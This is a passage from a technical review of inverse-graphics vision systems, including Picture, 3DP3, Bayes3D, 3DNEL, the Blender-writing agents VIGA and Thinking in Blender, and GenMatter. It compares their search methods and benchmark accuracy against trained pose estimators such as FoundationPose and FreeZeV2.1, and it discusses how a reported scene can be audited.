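The road-finding program has an easier search, with six variables for the geometry of the road and one for the tolerance. Mansinghka and colleagues ran it on 80 frames from KITTI, a collection of videos recorded from a car, and measured how accurately it separated lane from non-lane. With colour statistics from the best single training image, it scored 64.56%, below the 68.31% of an earlier system built for the task. With statistics from ten training images to choose among, it scored 74.60%. The earlier system also needed the camera's parameters and a rough division of each image into regions, which the road-finding program had to infer.

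The ten-point improvement came from a better model of what roads look like, with the same search method. More searching might not have fixed the weaker version, because it may have scored a wrong road above the right one. The program could not represent intersections, and on a frame that contained one, the samples spread over several quite different roads. A search that returned only the best-scoring road would have hidden that uncertainty.

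### Proposals that use the image

Blind changes waste most of their renderings. As Kulkarni and colleagues explain, they had restricted the earlier programs to scenes with few variables, simple shapes and little variation in appearance. A face program in Picture has about 800 coefficients, divided among the shape and texture of the nose, eyes, lips and outline. Changing these one at a time would be hopeless. One of Picture's methods, elliptical slice sampling, changes them all together by mixing the current face with a random face from the prior:

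new face = √(1 − a²) × current face + a × random face

The new face differs slightly from the old one in every coefficient when a is close to zero, and is almost a fresh guess when a is close to one. The method works well when the coefficients have a Gaussian prior, because the mixture then has the same prior distribution as the two faces being mixed.

But the random face still doesn't depend on the photograph, so Picture also learns to make proposals from the image. It first runs the face program about 100,000 times without a photograph, producing random faces with known coefficients. Because the coefficients are known, nobody has to label photographs for this. Picture stores each face's coefficients alongside features of its rendering, which come from a network trained to classify images. When given a photograph, it finds the stored renderings with the most similar features and proposes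 variations on their faces.

The proposals can be biased without biasing the result. Suppose the lookup proposes front-facing heads ten times too often relative to profiles. For a move from a profile to a front view, the ratio q(S → S′)/q(S′ → S) is then ten times what it would be with an unbiased lookup. The acceptance rule divides by this ratio, which removes the bias. In the experiments, Picture used learned proposals for a tenth of its moves and elliptical slice sampling for the rest. Over 50 independent runs, this mixture was faster and more accurate than slice sampling alone.

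Kulkarni and colleagues used a similar method for human bodies. They generated about 500,000 random poses and used an existing body-part detector to look up those resembling a photograph. About 100 runs with these proposals consistently did better than the same number without them. On roughly 50 images of people, many of them sitting and partly hidden, the full program also located body parts more accurately on average than the detector did. Its prior allowed knees to bend only in natural ways, which helped when a leg was hidden. Most of its failures were in the arms, where the contours used for scoring were noisy. Those contours came from a trained edge detector, so weaknesses in the edge detector could still affect the answer through the score.

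The 3DP3 system of Gothoskar and colleagues makes proposals from geometry instead. It uses iterative closest point, a method that pairs each point on an object's model with the nearest recorded depth point, finds the rigid movement that brings the pairs closest together, and repeats. 3DP3 then proposes random poses near this alignment. It also proposes small movements from the current pose, in case the method has aligned the model with the wrong part of the scene.

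3DP3 must also infer which objects rest on which. It stores these relations in a scene graph, a tree in which each object's parent is either another object or the world. If a mug's parent is a box, the mug's position is defined relative to the box, so moving the box moves the mug too. There are 1,296 possible trees for five objects. 3DP3 explores them by detaching an object from its parent, attaching it to a new parent, and recalculating the coordinates so that nothing in the scene moves.

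Because the change moves nothing, the rendering and the likelihood stay the same, so whether it is an improvement depends on the prior. Suppose a mug's base is exactly level with the top of a box. If the mug could float anywhere in a scene a metre high, its height would have a prior density of 0.01 per centimetre. If it rests on the box, 3DP3 allows a gap with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so the density at exact contact is about 0.4 per centimetre. Height alone favours contact by 40 to one. Once the program attaches the mug to the box, the box's depth pixels also help determine how the mug sits, even if something hides most of the mug.

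In tests on real images, Gothoskar and colleagues started 3DP3's search from poses given by DenseFusion, a trained network. They show several frames in which DenseFusion made a large error and the search corrected it. For a set of harder synthetic scenes, they replaced DenseFusion with another starting method and kept the same scene model. However, 3DP3 ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

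### Coarse grids and moving cameras

Bayes3D, the later system by Gothoskar and colleagues, is fast because it scores many scenes at once. It assumes that every object rests on the table on one of the six faces of its bounding box. For each choice of face, it then has to find two coordinates on the table and an angle of rotation.

Even so, dividing each number into 64 intervals gives 262,144 combinations. Bayes3D divides the possibilities into large cells, scores each cell at fixed points inside it, and chooses one at random with probability proportional to its score. Then it divides the chosen cell and repeats. With four intervals per number at each stage, three stages reach the same resolution after scoring 3 × 64 = 192 cells.

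In the coarse stages, Bayes3D may discard the right pose if it lies in a narrow peak between the test points, because its cell may get a low score. A random choice is safer than always taking the best cell, since a low-scoring cell may still be selected. The program also runs the procedure many times to produce many candidate scenes, called particles. It weights each particle by its posterior score divided by the probability density of proposing it, which corrects for cells that the procedure visits too often.

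When a table holds several objects, Bayes3D adds them to its scene one at a time. It first explains the image with a single object and treats most of the other points as outliers. As it adds objects, fewer points are left as outliers, and the program can lower its estimates of noise and outliers. The high tolerance at the start plays much the same role as the blur in the letter-reading program.

A graphics processor suits this method because the cells don't depend on one another. Bayes3D can render and score 2,048 hypotheses in parallel. Video makes the search easier, because the last frame is a good guide to the next. In a particle filter, the program slightly moves each particle, which is one hypothesis about the scene, then renders it and weights it by how well it fits the new frame. It then replaces poor particles with copies of good ones.

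Gothoskar and colleagues tested this on synthetic 120-frame videos in which a camera moved around one object, and they gave the program the camera's pose in the first frame. For a mustard bottle, Bayes3D processed 103 frames per second at a resolution of 25 × 25 pixels, with errors of 0.13 centimetres and 1.5 degrees. At 50 × 50 pixels, it processed 82 frames per second and the errors fell to 0.002 centimetres and 0.84 degrees. At 200 × 200 pixels, the speed fell to 14.5 frames per second and the accuracy barely improved. A power drill was harder, with errors of 0.27 centimetres and 1.3 degrees even at the highest resolution. All these results come from clean conditions and a known starting pose. The filter would have no good particles to copy if the camera jerked so far between frames that none landed near its new pose.

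### Following the slope

Random proposals can change any part of a scene, but they don't use the direction of the error. A differentiable renderer supplies that direction. Along with the predicted image, it provides derivatives that show how each pixel would change if the scene changed slightly. Combining these with the residual gives the gradient of the score, and the program moves every continuous variable a little way uphill:

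new scene = current scene + step size × gradient of the log-posterior

The term "gradient descent" comes from treating the negative of this score as an error to reduce. For the face program, estimating the slope by changing one coefficient slightly at a time would take about 800 extra renderings. Automatic differentiation can compute all the derivatives in one backward pass through the calculation.

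For a single depth pixel with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the predicted distance d is (y − d)/σ², where y is the reading. If the predicted surface is too far away, the derivative is negative, so gradient ascent moves the surface closer. This doesn't work for moving a box sideways in front of a wall. Each pixel shows either the box or the wall, so its predicted depth jumps when the edge of the box crosses it, and the derivative with respect to the box's sideways position is zero between jumps. Differentiable renderers deal with this by softening or approximating the edges.

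The outlier term that makes a score robust also weakens the gradient. In the earlier five-pixel example, a pixel wrong by a metre got almost all its probability from the outlier term, which doesn't depend on d, so that pixel contributes almost no gradient to move the surface toward the right place. A plain Gaussian score would give the pixel a strong gradient, but it would do the same for a pixel corrupted by a stray reflection. A common compromise is to start with a tolerant score and tighten it as the fit improves.

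Gradients also can't add an object or turn a mug into a cup, because these changes can't be made in small steps. So Picture uses them only for continuous variables. It offers Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the scene like a ball on a hilly surface. The program gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to calculate where it rolls, and then accepts or rejects the new position based on its score. Kulkarni and colleagues report that this can "somewhat accelerate inference" for human bodies.

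Other researchers use gradients to fit neural representations of whole scenes, which can reproduce the views very closely. Gothoskar and colleagues point out in their account of Bayes3D that these methods typically need many images and don't divide the scene into related objects. A gradient also leads only to the nearest peak, so gradient methods can get trapped when the starting scene is far from the target. In *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to try a different kind of proposer.

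### Agents that write the scene as code

The agent VIGA uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. Given a picture, the model writes a program for Blender, a free 3D graphics package. VIGA runs the program, renders the scene, and shows the model the result beside the original picture. The model can move the camera around the scene and zoom in on details. It then describes what is wrong, revises the program and tries again. Unlike gradient descent, this procedure can add a fireplace or replace a chair in one step.

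VIGA keeps a record of its most recent attempts, which helps it choose numerical values. In one example, a basketball sinks into a table at one height and sits wrongly at another, so the agent tries 0.75, between its earlier guesses of 0.7 and 0.8. Without the record, the agent tends to alternate between wrong answers or lose objects it placed earlier.

Yin and colleagues built BlenderBench, a benchmark of 27 tasks in three groups. In camera adjustment, the agent has to find the viewpoint of the target image. In fixed-view editing, it changes objects or lighting without moving the camera. In exploratory editing, it has to both find the viewpoint and make the changes. Many target images have a different artistic style or contain guiding arrows, so a perfect answer need not match every pixel.

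They report an average improvement of 124.7% over asking the model to write the program in one attempt. That figure averages percentage changes over two models and two search budgets, and it is misleading on its own because some of the starting scores were close to zero. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rating for exploratory editing rose more than sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.61, but this is still a poor result on a scale that usually goes up to 5. Newer models may do much better.

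*Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent has trouble correcting shape, material, layout and lighting together, because an error in one can hide an error in another. Its system first lists the objects and their parts, builds four rough versions of the scene, and picks the most complete. It then works on geometry, materials, layout and lighting in separate stages, in that order. During the materials stage, for instance, the agent's tool permits changes only to materials.

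Each stage has a generator that edits the scene and a verifier that compares the rendering with the picture. Both are Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. The verifier's open-ended criticism varied from attempt to attempt, which left the generator without a fixed goal, so He and colleagues made the verifier write a checklist. The verifier must approve the scene once it meets the checklist. If the rounds run out first (five for geometry, three each for materials and layout, and two for lighting), the verifier chooses the best attempt so far.

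Working in this order makes the search manageable, but it can also lead to local optima. A wrong shape in the geometry stage can distort all the later decisions, and the later stages can't change it. He and colleagues suggest returning to earlier stages at the end, though this would require even more calls to a model that already takes a lot of compute.

### What does the comparison?

Neither VIGA nor the agent in *Thinking in Blender* uses a likelihood to decide what to change. In VIGA, the vision-language model compares the rendering with the target and writes down the differences. When VIGA generates several candidate edits, it chooses the one whose rendering is most similar to the target in CLIP's features. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. In *Thinking in Blender*, the verifier makes the decision.

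BlenderBench scores results using a pixel loss, a distance based on CLIP, and GPT-4o's ratings of task completion, spatial accuracy, detail and visual quality. These measures don't always agree. The table compares VIGA with BlenderAlchemy, an earlier agent that has no memory of past attempts. Both use GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Task and candidates per step | Agent | Pixel loss (lower is better) | CLIP distance (lower is better) | GPT-4o rating (higher is better) |
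|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera adjustment, 1 | BlenderAlchemy | 10.62 | 17.68 | 1.75 |
| Camera adjustment, 1 | VIGA | 8.56 | 18.19 | 1.44 |
| Fixed-view editing, 4 | BlenderAlchemy | 1.95 | 2.47 | 3.53 |
| Fixed-view editing, 4 | VIGA | 2.94 | 3.50 | 3.83 |

In the first comparison, VIGA does better on pixels but worse on CLIP and the GPT-4o measure. In the second, it does worse on pixels and CLIP but better on the GPT-4o measure. These are selected cases, and VIGA does better on most measures in most of the tests. But with only 27 tasks and no independent measurement of which scenes were right, there is no good way to settle the disagreements between the measures.

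More search also had mixed effects. Giving VIGA four candidates per step instead of one raised its GPT-4o rating for camera adjustment from 1.44 to 3.25. But in exploratory editing, its final CLIP distance worsened from 17.91 to 22.84, even though CLIP selected the candidates. The edit with the best immediate score may have led to a worse position later, or the worse result may be due to chance, since there were so few tasks.

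He and colleagues compared their system with VIGA on two sets of synthetic scenes, using Claude Opus 4.7 for both systems. They used six measures of similarity between the rendering and the reference, two based on fixed formulas applied to pixels and four based on trained networks. *Thinking in Blender* came first on all four network-based measures and on one pixel measure, peak signal-to-noise ratio. It came behind VIGA on the other pixel measure, structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

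Its signal-to-noise ratio on the first set was 13.58 decibels, or a root-mean-square error of about 21% of the full brightness range. VIGA without its specialist 3D tools had an error of about 24%. So the new system was better at producing something recognisable, but its renderings still differed greatly from the originals. Where reference shapes were available, He and colleagues aligned the reconstructed shapes with them before measuring, and one of the two alignment methods can bend a shape. The results may therefore make all the systems look somewhat more accurate than they are.

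A trained judge has an advantage when the pictures differ in ways that don't matter. It can ignore a painterly style or a guiding arrow, while a pixel measure counts both as errors. A poor model of appearance can also make an explicit score misleading, as in the road-finding program. But like 3DNEL's score, a rating of 3 out of 5 can't be converted into odds between two scenes, and an auditor needs the same network to reproduce it. Another run may also give a different rating.

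The more serious loss is that the verifier is no longer independent of the generator. If a model can't tell which way a mug's handle points, it may write a scene with the handle on the wrong side and then approve the rendering. Putting the generator and verifier in separate conversations doesn't remove a weakness they share. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's spatial perception limits their agent. They found that GPT-4o often failed to move the camera far enough to see the whole scene, and so couldn't finish most complex reconstructions.

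The agents produce a program that anyone can run, so another person can render the scene and apply a different measure, including one that uses no trained network. With a depth camera, for example, the language model could write the scene and 3DP3's formula could score it. Neither agent's loop includes such a score.

### Why the proposer need not be trusted

It doesn't matter whether a proposal came from chance, a neural network, a language model or a person's guess, as long as the final score is explicit and computed separately. A ridiculous proposal wastes one rendering and is then rejected for its low score. This is why 3DP3 could start from DenseFusion's mistakes and still end with a better pose. The engineer has to trust the renderer, the prior and the likelihood, which are the same for every proposal, but not the much larger network that suggested the scene.

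Reporting probabilities is harder than finding a best scene. Metropolis-Hastings needs the proposal probability q for both the proposed move and the move back. A program can calculate these probabilities for Picture's lookup and Bayes3D's cells. A language model can also assign a probability to a piece of text, but it might reach the same scene through a vast number of plans and programs, and their total probability usually can't be calculated. Its suggestions can still be compared by score, but turning them into reliable probabilities, such as 60% for the cup and 40% for the mug, takes further work.

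Ranking proposed scenes can't reveal a better one that was never proposed. Suppose each guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing close enough to the right scene for the search to find it. After 100,000 independent guesses, there is still about a 37% chance that none has landed close enough. The program would then return the best scene it had found, and it would miss the right one even if all its calculations were correct.

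Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal a failure when the runs give different results, as the unsuccessful runs of the letter-reading program did. Agreement is weaker evidence of success, because every run may use the same proposer and miss the same possibility. Mixing learned and ordinary moves, as Picture does, is one protection against this, since the ordinary moves can eventually reach scenes that the lookup would never produce. A large residual can also be a sign that the search has missed something, though it doesn't identify the missing scene.

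Some failures look similar but occur because more than one scene fits the image. In one of He and colleagues' test pictures, a basket hides most of its contents. Their agent filled it with round loaves, but the original scene contained bread sticks. Both fit the visible outline, so the two would have tied even if the agent had proposed bread sticks. A sampler could have reported both possibilities, but the agent returned a single scene.

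Anyone can challenge the answer by proposing a scene that fits better. A person who suspects that the mug is a cup can render the cup, score it against the same depth map and compare the results. If no challenge succeeds, the answer is still only the best scene anyone has tried, unless a proof rules out the rest.

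## How accurate are these systems compared with trained networks?

Researchers have mostly compared inverse graphics with trained networks on one task, estimating the poses of known objects. Many of the tests use YCB-Video, a set of recordings of 21 household objects, including a cracker box, a mug and two clamps of different sizes. Each recording is labeled with the true poses of its objects, so researchers can measure the error in each estimate.

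This task is easier than perceiving an unfamiliar room, because the program usually gets a list of the objects in the picture and only has to work out their positions and orientations.

### 3DP3 and the networks of its day

In 2021, Gothoskar and colleagues compared 3DP3 with DenseFusion, a 2019 network that estimates poses from colour and depth, on 2,949 real images from YCB-Video. 3DP3 had learned the shape of each object from five synthetic images. To measure the error, the researchers placed one copy of the object's model in the estimated pose and another in the true pose, and averaged the distance from each point on one copy to the closest point on the other. The table gives the share of images in which this average was below half a centimetre, for some of the objects and for all 21 together.

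| Object | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contacts | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Large clamp | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Cracker box | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mug | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Tuna can | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Master Chef can | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 21 objects | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

3DP3 did better than DenseFusion on 17 objects, worse on three and equally well on one. The middle column shows results for a version of 3DP3 that could not infer which objects rest on which. That version achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, so most of the gain came from scoring poses against the depth map and only a little from inferring the scene graph.

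3DP3 started its search from DenseFusion's estimates, so the test does not show how well 3DP3 would have done on real images without the network.

The improvement is also mostly in precision, since 3DP3 usually refined poses that were already roughly right. With a threshold of 2 centimetres, both systems average 97%, and DenseFusion does slightly better on the extra-large clamp. 3DP3 may have corrected serious mistakes that these figures don't show, because the error measure gives little penalty for some wrong orientations. A box turned upside down fills almost the same space, so every point on it is still close to a point on the correctly placed box.

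Gothoskar and colleagues also tested 3DP3 on 2,000 synthetic images of harder scenes, this time starting without DenseFusion's help. The set had 500 images each of single objects, stacks of two, objects partly outside the picture, and objects partly hidden by others. 3DP3 got a larger share of poses within half a centimetre of the correct position than DenseFusion did in 18 of the 20 combinations of five objects and four kinds of scene. Robust6D, another trained network, never got more than 3% of its poses within that distance.

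3DP3 and DenseFusion differed most in their worst estimates. For a soup can standing alone, the most accurate quarter of each system's poses had errors of up to 0.35 centimetres. Three-quarters of 3DP3's poses had errors of up to 0.41 centimetres, compared with 1.11 centimetres for DenseFusion.

The synthetic images may have been unusually hard for the networks. DenseFusion placed the cracker box within half a centimetre in 79% of the real images, but in only 16% of the synthetic images that showed it alone on a table. Nothing hid the box in those images, so the drop probably came from the new viewpoints or the images' artificial look. Coping with such changes is an advantage for 3DP3, but the result is weaker evidence about clutter and occlusion than the names of the scene types suggest.

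3DP3's clearest loss was on the cracker box in the scenes with occlusion, where it scored 0.37 against DenseFusion's 0.59, although both systems always placed the box within a centimetre. The box appears in all 500 of these images, apparently with one of the other four objects each time, so it is probably the object in front. Results varied widely for the objects probably behind it. 3DP3 scored 0.71 on the Master Chef can and DenseFusion scored 0.04, but neither scored above 0.06 on the sugar box or the soup can.

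Gothoskar and colleagues note that 3DP3 was slow, and that its model of the world let objects pass through each other and had no rule about whether a stack would fall over.

### Getting more out of the same networks

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues tested 3DNEL under the rules of the BOP Challenge, a public competition in pose estimation. BOP measures three kinds of error between the estimated and true poses: the mismatch in the visible surface, the distance in space, and the distance in the image. For each kind, it calculates the share of objects whose estimated pose passes at several thresholds, from strict to lenient. Average recall is the mean of all these shares. A rough pose can pass the lenient thresholds and fail the strict ones, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the poses are right.

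On BOP's version of YCB-Video, which contains 4,123 objects to locate, 3DNEL reached an average recall of 84.85%, compared with 80.00% for SurfEMB, the trained estimator whose networks it uses. 3DNEL also took its object detector from CosyPose, another trained system, which scored 71.42%. All these networks were trained only on synthetic images.

3DNEL also made fewer bad mistakes than SurfEMB, with less than half as many poses having a visible-surface error above 0.5. SurfEMB estimates each object separately, and in one picture it put both clamps in the same place, at the back. 3DNEL avoided this mistake because it renders all the objects together. If both clamps are at the back, the rendering doesn't account for the depth readings from the clamp in front, and the score falls.

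Some of the gain may come from better use of depth. SurfEMB compares poses using colour and uses the depth map only for a rough correction. When Zhou and colleagues removed depth from 3DNEL's score, its recall fell to 50.85%, far below SurfEMB's. Recall was 82.73% when they started 3DNEL's search from SurfEMB's poses instead of its own coarse search. Neither test shows how well SurfEMB would do if it used depth as thoroughly as 3DNEL but without joint rendering.

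The improvement was also uneven. Of the 12 videos in the test set, 3DNEL did better on eight, worse on three and equally well on one. The largest difference was on a video where recall rose from 59.8% to 84.1%. The gains over SurfEMB were smaller on two other datasets, at 2.7 and 0.7 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues describe 3DNEL's accuracy as on par with the state of the art. This is generous, because a trained estimator called GDRNPP was more accurate in the same comparison, scoring 90.6%. They point out that GDRNPP appeared at about the same time as 3DNEL and needed extensive tuning. The tuning is a reasonable point in 3DNEL's favour if engineers have to set up a new system for each job.

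### Trained estimators that also render

GDRNPP had trained on the objects in the test. MegaPose, the only estimator in the same 2023 comparison that could also handle new objects, scored 63.3%. These results could have suggested that trained networks needed long preparation for each object, and that an explicit model would have the advantage in this respect.

By November 2023, according to BOP, NVIDIA's FoundationPose had reached 88.2% on YCB-Video without training on any of the objects. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 competition, in which each entrant received 3D models of the test objects and had five minutes per object, on one graphics processor, to prepare. The best recall for new objects across seven datasets rose from 67.4% in 2023 to 82.1% in 2024, compared with a 2023 record of 85.6%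 for objects that a system had trained on.

The table compares 3DNEL with three of the 2024 entries and with PoseDETR, a much faster system that BOP dates to January 2026. PoseDETR uses only colour images and is trained on the test objects.

| System | Preparation for the test objects | Recall on YCB-Video | Recall on seven datasets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DNEL | 3D models and trained networks | 84.9% | not given | about 1 s per object |
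| FoundationPose | 3D models | 88.9% | 73.4% | 29.3 s per image |
| Co-op (fast version) | 3D models | 88.6% | 75.9% | 0.8 s per image |
| FreeZeV2.1 | 3D models | 91.5% | 82.1% | 24.9 s per image |
| PoseDETR | 3D models and training | 67.9% | 59.6% | 0.012 s per image |

Entrants measured the times on their own computers, so small differences mean little. But images in the YCB-Video test contain four to five objects on average, so 3DNEL would need several seconds per image. Co-op is faster and more accurate than 3DNEL, even though it hadn't trained on those objects.

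Rendering no longer separates the two approaches, because many trained estimators also render. As Zhou and colleagues explain, these systems render the object in a rough pose and give the rendering and the photograph to a network, which predicts how to move the object. This is a form of analysis-by-synthesis with a trained network in place of the explicit likelihood, and the system usually treats each object separately. FoundationPose has also become a component of other systems, including several versions of FRTPose, which came just behind the winner in 2024 and use it to refine their poses.

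The winner, FreeZeV2.1, depends less on training for the task than its score might suggest. It renders 162 views of each object and describes the surface using two pretrained networks, which it doesn't train further. It then matches these descriptions in 3D and adjusts the pose using iterative closest point, the geometric method 3DP3 uses for its proposals. These last steps are ordinary geometry, though the system has no probability model of the whole scene.

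A trained comparison can fail in ways that an explicit one would not. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Co-op on a harder task, in which the program doesn't know beforehand which objects are present. They measured average precision, which also penalises false detections. Co-op scored 69.3 with its first rough poses, but only 66.9 after it refined five candidates for each object and used a network to choose among them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's training, in which the rendering and the photograph always showed the same object, so the network was unreliable when they showed different ones. A depth likelihood avoids this problem because it isn't trained, though it can't tell apart two objects of the same shape.

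This harder task also shows how much the usual test leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues found that most missing or inaccurate poses came from mistakes in the first step, when the system looks for objects in the flat image. For new objects, the best detector had an average precision of 52.0, compared with 79.8 for objects a detector had been trained on. 3DNEL is somewhat protected from these mistakes because it can search the entire image. Its recall fell to 72.08% without CosyPose's detector, but was still slightly above CosyPose's. 3DP3's results don't measure detection, since it received the object types in advance.

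The 2024 results also suggest that systems that score depth alone may be much less accurate than the best colour-and-depth systems on a shared test. One method took only depth images as input, along with detections supplied by the organisers. The better of its two versions had a recall of 47.5% across the seven datasets and 45.4% on YCB-Video. This is only one method, so it doesn't show the limit of what depth can provide.

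Trained estimators have probably improved since then. BOP (2025) reports slightly higher best scores up to 2024, at 82.5% for new objects and 86.0% for familiar ones. It also describes three new industrial datasets for its next challenge, with piles of parts for robots to pick from bins. BOP announced the winners of that challenge in November 2025, but in June 2026 the newest challenge report on its site was still the one on 2024. Leaderboard records can only rise, so 3DNEL trails on YCB-Video by at least as much now as it did then.

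### Learning a new object

The case for explicit models is stronger when there is little training data. Gothoskar and colleagues designed Bayes3D to learn an object's shape from a few depth images and use it immediately. Unlike 3DNEL, Bayes3D uses no pretrained networks.

The researchers compared the system with small networks that they had trained themselves on synthetic images. In one test, each system had to give a probability distribution over the angle of a mug whose handle was sometimes out of sight, and it lost points if it was confident and wrong. In the other, a hammer or a dumbbell stood behind a cracker box, and the systems had to give the probability of each.

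Bayes3D matched or outperformed the networks with much less training data. It was also more robust when Gothoskar and colleagues moved the objects slightly outside the range of the training images. To match it, the networks needed about 7 million parameters for the mug and 3.15 million for the hidden object. These networks took up 27.9 and 12.6 megabytes, while Bayes3D's object models took up 16 kilobytes.

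The conditions of these comparisons favoured Bayes3D. It assumes that every object rests on a table, which was true in the tests, and its renderer had the geometry built in, while each network had to learn it from examples. The networks were also simple, so the results don't show how Bayes3D compares with the leading pose estimators. Gothoskar and colleagues did not test Bayes3D on YCB-Video or any of BOP's other datasets.

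Since then, trained networks have also come to need fewer labelled photographs. If an engineer has a 3D model of an object, a graphics program can produce as many labelled pictures of it as a network needs, so collecting and labelling real photographs of the object is no longer necessary. BOP describes one entry to the 2025 challenge that does this for new objects. It trains a separate network on each object for about four and a half minutes, using renderings of the object and 1,600 background photographs.

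The difference is greater when there is no 3D model. 3DP3 can build a rough one from five depth images, and Bayes3D can build one from a handful of views with a calibrated camera. Both first need images of the object by itself, and 3DP3 also needs the object's identity. In 2024, BOP added a task in which entrants learn new objects from videos instead of 3D models, but few took part. For finding objects in the 2D image, without estimating their poses, the best score without models was 31.9, compared with 39.0 for the best system with models on the same datasets. Neither approach has yet shown in an open competition that it can estimate poses well without a 3D model.

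### Following objects through video

A particle filter can also track an object that is out of sight. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a synthetic video in which a sugar box slides behind a cracker box and comes out on the other side. 3DNEL kept 400 hypotheses about the sugar box's position, which spread out while the box was hidden and converged when it reappeared. With only 50 hypotheses, the program lost track of the sugar box.

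3DNEL's recall rose above 92% on all but one of the 12 YCB-Video recordings, in which the objects stay still and the camera moves. The program had the objects' true poses in the first frame and the information that nothing in the scene was moving, and it used both without retraining. SurfEMB had neither, so the result shows how easily 3DNEL can use extra information, but it isn't a fair comparison between the two.

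Gothoskar's MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling 3D Scene Perception via Probabilistic Programming* (2025), presents a later system, Gen3D, which represents matter at several levels of detail and tracks it in real time. Gothoskar describes the tracking as competitive with vision transformers, a leading type of image network, and with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs. If so, Gen3D is a big change from 3DP3, which was much slower than the networks of its day. But the comparison is the developer's own assessment, which is weaker evidence than a result on BOP's shared tests.

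The most varied tests come from *GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), which divides a scene into small regions of matter and groups the regions that move together. It doesn't need a 3D model of any object or try to name the objects. It looks for the groups of moving matter that best explain estimates from two pretrained networks, rather than the raw pixels. RAFT estimates optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between frames, and Video Depth Anything estimates depth.

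The simplest test uses only moving dots. Li and colleagues made 27 short clips in which some dots moved with an object and others flickered at random, and asked 150 people whether two coloured dots belonged to the same object. For these clips, GenMatter estimated the motion by fitting geometric transformations to the dots instead of using RAFT. Differences in its accuracy between clips accounted for 86% of the variation in people's accuracy, compared with 4% for FlowSAM, a trained network that separates objects by their motion. For versions of GenMatter that didn't group the regions, the figures were 35% and 41%.

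In this test, GenMatter was meant to match people's judgments, including their mistakes. In one clip with slow sliding motion, 84% of people wrongly judged that the two dots were on the same object, and GenMatter made the same mistake in 88% of its runs. The result is good evidence about human vision, but an engineer might prefer a system that judged the clip correctly.

Li and colleagues then made 140 videos of objects turning in front of backgrounds with the same texture, so that a single frame shows almost nothing of the object. They compared GenMatter with FlowSAM and with SegAnyMo, which tracks points and groups them with a trained network. The overlap score in the table is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two cover together.

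| System | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with the true object |
|---|---|---|
| GenMatter | 94% | 0.72 |
| FlowSAM | 87% | 0.67 |
| SegAnyMo | 33% | 0.26 |

GenMatter had a higher overlap score than FlowSAM on 111 of the 140 videos, and a higher score than SegAnyMo on 133. The depth estimates were sometimes unreliable on these textures, but GenMatter still classified 89% of pixels correctly without them. Most of the information came from RAFT's optical flow, so this success is partly due to a trained network that still works on camouflaged objects.

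The advantage disappeared on ordinary videos of people, animals and other moving things. Li and colleagues found that GenMatter scored 0.79 and CoTracker3, a network trained on simulated videos to follow points, scored 0.78, with margins of error much larger than the difference. For this test, GenMatter also used appearance features from DINO and an initial division of the scene from SAM2, both large pretrained networks. The measure only checked whether points stayed on the right object, so a point that slid from a dog's ear to its tail would still count as correct.

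GenMatter processed 0.8 frames per second when it used all the data. Using one point in 128 raised this to 9.8 frames per second with no significant loss of accuracy. It did less well when an object was completely hidden, since it has no good way to find the object again.

### Where explicit inversion competes

Accuracy alone is now a weak reason to use explicit inversion for a robot that handles familiar products and has 3D models of them. It was a respectable reason in 2021 and 2023, but trained estimators have since become more accurate, and the faster ones need less than a second per image. An engineer would need another reason to choose 3DNEL over Co-op today, such as wanting a range of possible poses when a mug's handle is hidden.

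These systems are likely to compare better with trained networks when the scene differs from anything in the training data, or when there is extra information that a network has no input for. GenMatter's results on dots and camouflage are the strongest recent evidence for this, although Li and colleagues designed those tests themselves. Bayes3D's small experiments also support it for objects seen only a few times. In both cases, the model's assumptions about geometry or motion replace many training examples, and the benefit depends on those assumptions being right.

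Combining the two approaches also worked in both YCB-Video tests. 3DP3 improved on DenseFusion's poses, and 3DNEL improved on SurfEMB while using the same networks. But DenseFusion and SurfEMB left much room for improvement, and neither compared poses with the depth map as thoroughly as the explicit systems did. The best estimators of 2024 already render the object and refine its pose against colour and depth. A more useful experiment now would be to give their poses to an explicit scorer that renders the whole scene, and count how many mistakes it corrects and how many correct poses it makes wrong.

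## What can be checked in a rendered explanation that a classifier's output does not offer?

Trained estimators are now more accurate on familiar objects, so the case for explicit inversion depends more on whether people can catch its mistakes. An auditor who has the scene hypothesis, the sensor data and the program's settings can run five checks before anyone knows whether the hypothesis is correct, and a sixth after learning that it is wrong.

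### Five checks on a reported scene

An auditor can test a rule about distances on a scene hypothesis, but not on a label such as "mug". Suppose a robot arm may move at full speed only if nothing is within 2 metres. A short program can calculate the distance from the arm to the nearest point on each object in the hypothesis. If an object is 1.8 metres away, the arm may not move at full speed, and the auditor knows which object is responsible. If the system reports samples from the posterior, the program can test each one. If 12 out of 400 equally weighted samples place an object within 2 metres, the estimated probability that something is that close is 3%.

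A pass covers only the objects in the hypothesis, so an object that the search missed can't cause a failure, however close it is. With a depth camera, the auditor can partly fill this gap by checking the original depth readings. A reading of 3 metres is evidence that the line of sight is clear for about that distance, but a pixel with no reading isn't evidence of empty space, and the readings don't show whether the hidden region behind a box is empty.

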